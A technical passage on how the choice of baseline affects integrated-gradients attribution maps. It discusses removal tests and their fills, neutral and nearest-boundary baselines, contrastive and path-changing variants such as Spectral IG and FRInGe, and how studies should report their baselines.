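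Insertion reached only 0.42 even with a network that ignored unfamiliar colours. One possible reason is that the output probability saturates. The network's logits are pixel counts, so a lead of five pixels over a single rival colour already gives a probability of 0.993. In a test that tracks probabilities, most steps therefore add or remove relevant pixels without visibly changing the output.

Deletion tests on trained networks have the same weakness in a milder form. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random noise in place of an attribution map as a control, and compared replacing the deleted pixels with zeros and with random noise. It concluded that the output falls both because the deleted pixels carried information and because isolated replaced pixels make the image unfamiliar to the network. A map whose highest scores are scattered across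 a photograph can therefore do better on the test because deleting those pixels leaves speckles.

IG often produces such maps. In tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts. Removing the pixels that IG ranked highest lowered the output much faster at first than using the rankings from occlusion or from a method that passes relevance backwards through the layers, but the output then levelled off. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, small alterations that mislead a network, and found no such effect for the other two methods. IG's fast initial drop may therefore show where the network is fragile rather than which parts of the photograph supported its answer.

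The *Distill* article points out that IG and expected gradients also rely on artificial images, since the training data doesn't contain blends of a baseline and a photograph. The removal test still has this problem too, so a map and a test can share the same kind of error, especially when they use the same baseline.

### Subtracting deletion from insertion

According to Picard and colleagues, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff found in 2024 that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the fill. As a remedy, they proposed combining the two tests into the symmetric relevance gain, the insertion score minus the deletion score, and the rankings became more consistent. Kim and colleagues use the same difference in their 2026 table and expect it to cancel biases caused by modifying the images.

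Picard and colleagues tried the remedy with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills. The ranking still depended on the fill, and they describe it as no more stable than the rankings from the separate tests. They argue that the original study saw an improvement because its fills removed relatively little information, so the study did not include the harder cases.

The linear model supports the objection. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives

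$$\mathrm{Ins} - \mathrm{Del} = 2\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d - j + 1)\,s_{i_j} - d\,\big(f(x) - f(v)\big)$$

The last term is the same for every map, and the sum is the same one that determines the deletion ranking, so for any given fill the combined score ranks the maps exactly as deletion does. In the three-feature example, the black-baseline map ranks above the mid-grey one with a black fill (3.4 to 3.2) and below it with a mid-grey fill (2.4 to 3.2).

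Subtraction can still help in a deep network if unfamiliar images shift both curves by the same amount. But it cannot remove the dependence on the fill, because that dependence exists even in a model that handles unfamiliar images well.

### Retraining the network or finding a better fill

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a way to deal with unfamiliar images. In their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), researchers replace the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test sets with a fill value, then train a new network on the altered data. Because the new network trains on images containing the fill value, the altered test images resemble its training data. If its accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

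However, a test that retrains the network measures what the data contain, so it can give a bad score to a map that correctly describes what the original network used. The *Distill* article describes a dataset with two strongly correlated features and a network that uses only one of them. A correct map ranks that feature first. When the test removes it, the new network learns to use the other feature and remains accurate, so the map gets a bad score.

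The altered images can also leak information through the shape of the removed area. If a map always selects the outline of a bird, a bird-shaped hole still identifies the bird. Kim and colleagues ran a version of the removal test designed to reduce this leakage, and also ran ROAR on small CIFAR-10 images. They used a zero baseline for IG and Spectral IG in both tests, so the results compare attribution methods but not baselines.

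Other researchers keep the original network and try to replace the removed pixels with realistic content. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a correct map ranks the snow first. Picard and colleagues show that a model trained to complete images replaces the snow with more snow. The network's output hardly falls, so the correct map fails the test. In another of their examples, a scattered selection of pixels and a compact one produced almost the same reconstruction, so two very different maps would get the same score.

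The existing fills showed a trade-off. Fills that removed more information, measured by a larger fall in the logits, also made the images less like those the network was trained on. Many fills were also not neutral inputs, since a ResNet50V2 often assigned an image made entirely of fill to a class with high confidence.

They propose their own fill, an image optimised to make every activation in the network's second-to-last layer zero, so that the final layer outputs only its constants. This fill achieved a better trade-off than the others, partly because an image optimised to give the final layer no signal will almost inevitably score well on a measure based on the logits. The trade-off also doesn't show whether the fill ranks attribution maps correctly, which would require a known answer.

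### Questions that a removal test can answer

A removal test measures how much the output changes when particular features take particular values. If a user has a reason to care about those values, matching the fill to the baseline is appropriate. For the climate network, a researcher could replace the top-ranked grid points of the 2022 map with their 1850–1880 averages and see how much of the predicted 1.3 °C difference disappears. The result would show how well a map identifies the regions behind that difference, but not that 1850–1880 is a better baseline than 2070–2100.

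A fixed fill can therefore help compare methods that share a baseline. Any difference between their scores then comes from how the methods distribute credit, although unfamiliar images can still distort that difference. In the table from Kim and colleagues, each row gives this comparison for the three methods. Each column shows one method with different baselines, so its scores depend on both the quality of the map and how closely the baseline matches the fill.

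Comparing baselines requires testing each one with every fill, the values that replace the removed pixels. A map has a built-in advantage when its baseline matches the fill, so results from unmatched combinations are stronger evidence. If a map made with training samples also does well whether the test blurs pixels, blackens them or replaces them with noise, its success can't be due to a single match. The *Distill* article reported results for two fills and called for tests of the rest.

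If a map does no better than a random ranking under several fills, it probably doesn't rank the features by their influence on the output. The random control should remove pixels in clumps about as large as the map's, because scattered pixels and solid patches disturb a network differently even when they cover the same area.

A removal test is most convincing when the researcher names a region in advance, as with the corner patch in the altered MNIST digits. That experiment tested one hypothesis about one patch, without ranking thousands of pixels.

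## Rules and methods for choosing a baseline

A removal test favours whichever baseline matches its fill value, so users can't rely on it to choose a baseline. Researchers have therefore proposed rules for choosing one before computing any map, and methods meant to make the choice matter less.

### A near-zero score and no visible signal

In the 2017 paper that introduced IG, Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check that the network's score for the class is near zero at the baseline. By completeness, the attributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score. If a photograph scores 0.95 for "goldfinch" and the baseline scores 0.001, the attributions add up to 0.949, and a reader can treat the map as dividing up the photograph's own score. If the baseline scored 0.40, the map would account for only 0.55 of the photograph's score.

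Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal as well as score near zero, so that whatever the map shows comes from the input. A near-zero score alone doesn't ensure this, because someone can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that it scores zero for "elephant". If the altered photograph were the baseline, traces of it could appear in the map. For object recognition, they accept either a black image or an image of noise, but lean towards black on visual grounds, because its maps may show edges more cleanly.

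Text networks represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. For these networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding to mean "no signal". No word has this embedding, so the baseline is not a valid input. They justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero itself stands for a complete lack of importance. In their translation network, they set the embedding of every word to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

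The rule that a baseline's predicted probability should be near zero suits classifiers with many classes. If a network assigns equal probabilities to 1,000 classes, each gets 0.001, so one baseline can meet the rule for all of them. With two classes, a probability near zero for "tumour" means a probability near one for "healthy", so no baseline can meet the rule for both.

### Neutral baselines and Informed Baseline Search

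For two classes, the natural alternative is a neutral baseline, an input that the network scores equally for both classes. Izzo and colleagues proposed this in 2020, working backwards from a neutral output to an input that produces it. They compared this baseline with all-zero and maximum-distance baselines on credit-card and synthetic data. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) write in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that this inversion works only for single-layer networks, and they developed a search that works for deeper ones.

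Their Informed Baseline Search looks for points on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5:

1. Start from a data sample and compute the probability $p$ of one class.
2. Draw a random training sample $t$ from the class that the network currently considers less likely.
3. Move part of the way towards $t$.
4. Repeat until $p$ is within a chosen tolerance of 0.5.

At step $k$, the current point $b_k$ moves according to

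$$b_{k+1} = b_k + \gamma^k\,\big|p(b_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|\,(t_k - b_k)$$

At the first step, a point with $p = 0.9$ moves 40% of the way to its target. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later steps so that the search doesn't jump back and forth forever.

Morasso and colleagues say that the search is guaranteed to converge, but they prove only that any line between samples of opposite classes crosses the boundary, and that the steps have zero length only on the boundary. Neither fact ensures that the search reaches the boundary. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for instance, the steps shrink so fast that the point can cover at most 71% of the distance to a fixed target, and the boundary may lie further away.

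Repeating the search gives a collection of boundary points. The user picks the one closest to each input, so the baseline differs between inputs. Morasso and colleagues want the baseline to be neutral, to lie within the data distribution and to be the nearest such point to the input. They require the nearest point because gradients are large at the boundary, and a path that crosses it again mixes gradients from unrelated parts of the boundary. A straight path from the nearest boundary point can't cross again, because the second crossing would be closer to the input. With a finite sample of boundary points, this holds only approximately.

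They tested the search on four synthetic datasets with two classes each. Two of the datasets had two features, one had three, and the fourth contained 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information about the class. The networks classified 97.9% to 99.5% of the samples correctly. On the two-feature datasets, the points the search found lay on the boundary computed by SplineCAM, an exact method that works only in two dimensions. For the other datasets, a projection method called DeepView also placed the points on the boundary.

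These tests show that the search finds neutral points, which a user can also confirm by running the network on them. They provide much weaker evidence that the resulting maps are better. In the examples, IG gave only positive scores with the nearest boundary point and mixed signs with a distant one. Morasso and colleagues treat the positive scores as more accurate. They knew which pixels in the brain images were informative but did not measure how much of each map fell on those pixels. They acknowledge testing only IG and only synthetic data.

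Each step moves the point towards a training sample, so the result is a blend of samples. This may be harmless for clusters of numbers, but a blend of real photographs looks like a multiple exposure, unlike anything in the training data. Searching for the nearest boundary point without blending samples could instead produce an imperceptibly altered copy of the photograph, the kind of artificial baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about.

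### Four neutral baselines for one input

Neutrality alone doesn't fix a ranking. Take the earlier linear model, with weights (5, 1, 2) and the input (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), and suppose that the decision boundary is at an output of 4. Every baseline below is a valid image with an output of 4:

| Neutral baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Order by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
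| (0.8, 0, 0) | −3.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ |
| (0.2, 1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ |
| (0.37, 0.95, 0.61), the nearest | −1.33 | −0.05 | −0.21 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ |

The scores in each row add up to −1.6, apart from rounding in the last row. This is the difference between the model's output for the input, 2.4, and its output at the boundary. But $x_3$ scores zero against the uniform grey image and ranks first against (0.2, 1, 1). The neutral points form a plane when there are three features, and a surface with 50,175 dimensions when the input is a 224 by 224 greyscale image, which has 50,176 pixels.

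Requiring the nearest neutral point does single out one row, but the resulting map has an odd property. The shortest way to the boundary runs along the weights, so if the boundary is at an output of $t$, feature $i$ scores

$$\big(f(x) - t\big)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

The pixel values enter only through $f(x)$, which is the same for every feature. All inputs to this model therefore get the same map, apart from its scale and overall sign. The scores are negative here because the output is below the boundary. Scores for the predicted class would all be positive, whatever the features were. A positive score therefore doesn't show whether raising that feature would favour the class. Morasso and colleagues recognise this and advise users to inspect the average gradient and the distance from the baseline separately.

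The nearest point also depends on the units of measurement. In the example, $x_1$ receives 25/30, or 83%, of the total. Recording $x_1$ in units a tenth as large would change its weight to 0.5 and leave the model's outputs the same, but its share would fall to 0.25/5.25, or 5%. IG attributions with a fixed baseline would not change, because the baseline would be converted along with the input.

### Ignoring the output

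The near-zero and neutral rules both judge a baseline by the network's output. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the output should play no part in the choice. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and returns a box and class scores for each. One might want a baseline for which the class score and box coordinates are all zero. A black image gives neither, and nobody has a practical way to work backwards from those outputs to an image that gives both. In their view, the near-zero rule seemed to work because the last step of an image classifier pushes the probabilities of most classes towards zero.

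Cui and Fan propose choosing a valid input and using the network's output for it, whatever that is, as the point of comparison. If the input is a black image, for example, a map for the left edge of a box explains the difference between the edge's predicted position and where the network puts it for the black image.

Their argument is convincing for outputs that have no neutral value. A box edge at coordinate 0 lies at the border of the image, which is no more neutral than any other position. The climate network of Mamalakis and colleagues predicts a temperature, which has no decision boundary, so no neutral baseline is available for it.

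However, their rule lets the user choose any image, and their reasons for preferring black are weak. They say that people describe pictures relative to black and that the implicit baseline for pixel values is 0. The first claim describes a convention, and the second doesn't hold for a network whose preprocessing subtracts the mean. Their experiments can't show which baseline is better, because they evaluate maps by the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output between the image and the baseline. IG closes this gap for any baseline, given enough steps.

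A user who ignores the model's output on the baseline would also miss a useful warning about the map. The lesion detector described earlier, for example, gives a black image its highest possible output, which is why its map is misleading. Cui and Fan reduce this risk by reporting the baseline's output under their maps.

They also apply their rule when explaining an output in terms of a hidden layer. They run the baseline image through the earlier layers and use the resulting activations as the hidden layer's baseline. They criticise a method that implicitly sets all hidden activations to zero, because nobody can identify an image that produces those zero activations. The same objection applies to the zero baseline in Visual-TCAV.

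### Baselines from another class

Another approach is to choose the comparison explicitly by taking the baseline from a different class. GANMEX (2020) trains a generative network to produce a realistic image that belongs to a chosen class but stays close to the input. A map for a zebra image could use an image of a similar-looking horse as its baseline, and would explain why the network classified the image as a zebra rather than a horse.

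In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) use real samples as baselines to explain networks that detect cancer in microscope slides. Each slide is so large that software cuts it into patches and converts each patch to a list of features before classifying the slide. For a slide with a tumour, they draw the baseline patches at random from 30 slides without one. They rejected three alternatives. Zeros may have an unintended meaning among such features, the dataset mean favours the most common class, and patches drawn without regard to class may come from the same class as the slide.

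They also changed the quantity that IG explains. Let $g$ be the network's list of logits. Their score for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\big\lVert g\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - g(x')\big\rVert^2\, d\alpha$$

where the double bars denote the length of the list of differences. The scores sum to the squared distance between the logits of the input and those of the baseline, so the total is never negative. In a linear model with a single logit, each score equals the IG score multiplied by the total change in output. For the grey baseline in the table above, the IG scores of −2.0, 0.4 and 0 become 3.2, −0.64 and 0. A positive score therefore means that the feature moved the output away from its value at the baseline, in whichever direction, and the ranking by magnitude stays the same.

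Vu and colleagues tested their method on slides of breast, kidney and lung cancer. They started with patches from another class, restored the slide's own patches in order of attribution and recorded how soon the classification became correct. On the breast-cancer slides, their method scored 0.950 with one classifier and ordinary IG scored 0.891. With another classifier, the scores were 0.965 and 0.962. Plain gradients, which need no baseline, scored 0.893 and 0.961 with the same two classifiers, almost the same as IG.

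All the path methods used the same opposite-class patches as their baseline, so these results compare formulas, not baselines. Vu and colleagues give reasons for preferring that baseline to zeros or the mean, but they don't report a test of it. The test behind these results also starts from patches of another class, so using it to compare baselines would favour the one they chose.

The user still has to decide which other class to use, and which of its members. The kidney data include three types of cancer, so "opposite" has no single meaning. The map also depends on the random draw, because the formula subtracts one particular patch from another. Averaging over many draws, as expected gradients does with training samples, would reduce this effect. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics that averaged over background events and found that this can give more meaningful maps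 than a baseline of zeros.

The proposed rules also conflict when the baseline comes from another class. A slide without a tumour should score near zero for "tumour", as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, but it is full of signal. It isn't neutral, and any path from it to a tumour slide must cross the decision boundary, which Morasso and colleagues want to avoid. A user who wants to know what distinguishes a tumour slide from healthy tissue has a good reason to break both of their rules.

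### Changing the path but keeping the baseline

Other methods keep the baseline and replace IG's straight line with a different path. The general formula multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's movement at every point on the path and adds up the products:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the image reached at stage $\alpha$. The path can matter as much as the baseline. In the earlier example of $f = x_1 x_2$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gave each feature 0.5. A path that first raises $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives them 0 and 1, the same scores as IG with a baseline of (1, 0).

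Guided IG chooses its path step by step, each time moving the features whose gradients are currently smallest. This is meant to avoid regions where the output changes erratically, because gradients collected there add noise to the map.

Spectral IG, the method of Kim and colleagues, adds the large-scale structure of the image before the fine detail. It treats the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a table of numbers, separately for each colour channel, and applies singular value decomposition. This splits the table into simple patterns, ordered by how much of the difference each accounts for:

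$$x - x' = \sum_{r} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each pattern $u_r v_r^{\top}$ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and $\sigma_r$ is its strength. The path fades in the strongest patterns first, and the setting $\omega$ controls how much their fade-ins overlap. When $\omega$ is near 0, the patterns enter one after another, and when it is 1, they all enter together and the method becomes ordinary IG. Kim and colleagues set $\omega$ to 0.4. The method takes about 16% longer than IG.

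Neither method removes the dependence on the baseline. In a linear model the slopes are constant, so every path gives feature $i$ the same score, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and the reversals described earlier remain. Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline, usually black, as a limitation of their method. In Spectral IG, the baseline also affects the path, because the patterns come from the difference between the photograph and the baseline.

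Guided IG and Spectral IG treat baseline blindness differently. If Guided IG moves each feature only from its baseline value towards its actual value, a pixel that already matches the baseline never moves and scores zero. In Spectral IG, such a pixel can move away and come back. In a non-linear network, the slope may differ between the way out and the way back, so the pixel can get a nonzero score. For example, in a 2 by 2 image with three white pixels and one black one, a black baseline and an overlap of 0.4, the black pixel rises to about 0.41 before later patterns return it to 0. One of the white pixels reaches about 1.16, which is brighter than white, so the path also passes through invalid images.

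### FRInGe and the undecided prediction

FRInGe, developed by Martino and Tschiatschek, has no fixed baseline image. The user instead specifies a prediction that stands for the absence of evidence, normally one that gives all $C$ classes the same probability, $1/C$. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the network's prediction for the input, and plan a gradual route from it to the undecided prediction.
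2. Change the image slightly so that its prediction moves to the next point on the route.
3. Repeat until the end of the route, limiting how much the prediction and the pixels can change at each step.
4. Multiply each pixel's changes by the gradients of the target logit along the way, add them up, and reverse the sign because the path starts at the input.

The route in the first step comes from the geometry of probabilities. The square roots of a list of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. FRInGe follows the shortest arc between the two points. If $p$ is the prediction and $q$ the undecided one, the point at stage $\alpha$ is

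$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin\big((1-\alpha)\theta\big)\sqrt{p} + \sin(\alpha\theta)\sqrt{q}}{\sin\theta}, \qquad \cos\theta = \sum_{c}\sqrt{p_c\,q_c}$$

and squaring its coordinates gives probabilities again. With two classes and a starting prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway prediction is about 0.72 and 0.28.

Many images can produce an undecided prediction, so the baseline depends on how the method changes the pixels. In a two-class model built on the linear function above, every gradient of the prediction points along the weights. Without smoothing, FRInGe would therefore move toward the nearest neutral point, and the ranking would again not depend on the pixel values. Martino and Tschiatschek add penalties for speckled changes and speckled images, partly because imperceptible alterations can change a network's prediction. These penalties change the path and its endpoint, which changes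 the map.

The user can also choose a different target prediction, such as a tie between two classes. Among the technical settings, performance was most sensitive to the limit on pixel changes and the strength of the smoothing. Turning on the limit usually brought the sum of the attributions closer to the total that completeness requires, but left the final prediction further from undecided. Completeness holds for whatever image the method reaches, even if the prediction there still favours one class, so a sum close to that total doesn't show that the endpoint is neutral.

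Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe had the best average on five of the networks in an insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. Blur IG did better on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, but Martino and Tschiatschek say the blurring used in those tests may have favoured it. They had tuned FRInGe's settings separately for each network, using a score that included both ordinary tests.

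### Reporting the baseline

Every proposal still requires a choice, so readers need to know what a study chose. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item reporting checklist and group the assumptions behind an attribution map into five kinds: what a feature's absence means, the reference, the path, how inputs are perturbed, and the rule for propagating scores through a network. A study using IG would have to state at least the reference and the path. One using DeepLIFT would state the reference and the propagation rule, and one using occlusion would state how it altered the input.

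Labels such as "zero baseline" and "neutral baseline" are too vague to identify a baseline. "Zero" could mean zero before or after preprocessing, and "neutral" describes all four baselines in the table above. Reporting the baseline's values and the network's output for it would resolve both ambiguities. If a study finds its baseline by a search or a random draw, it would also need to save that baseline, because another run may produce a different one.

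Showing maps for several baselines lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice. In the three-feature example, the attributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ change sign from one neutral baseline to another, but the attribution of $x_1$ is negative for every valid neutral baseline, including those not in the table. A neutral baseline must produce an output of 4, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ can contribute at most 3, so the baseline value of $x_1$ must be at least 0.2, which is higher than the input's value of 0.1. A study could therefore report that $x_1$ lowers the output relative to any neutral baseline, but not relative to every baseline, because its attribution against black is +0.5.

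The baselines need to differ in ways that matter for the question. Black and very dark grey leave almost the same pixels blank, so agreement between their maps is weak evidence that the result doesn't depend on the baseline. Researchers should also choose the baselines before they see the maps, because someone who looks first can usually find one that supports the ranking they expected, as in the earlier example of the sliding grey baseline.
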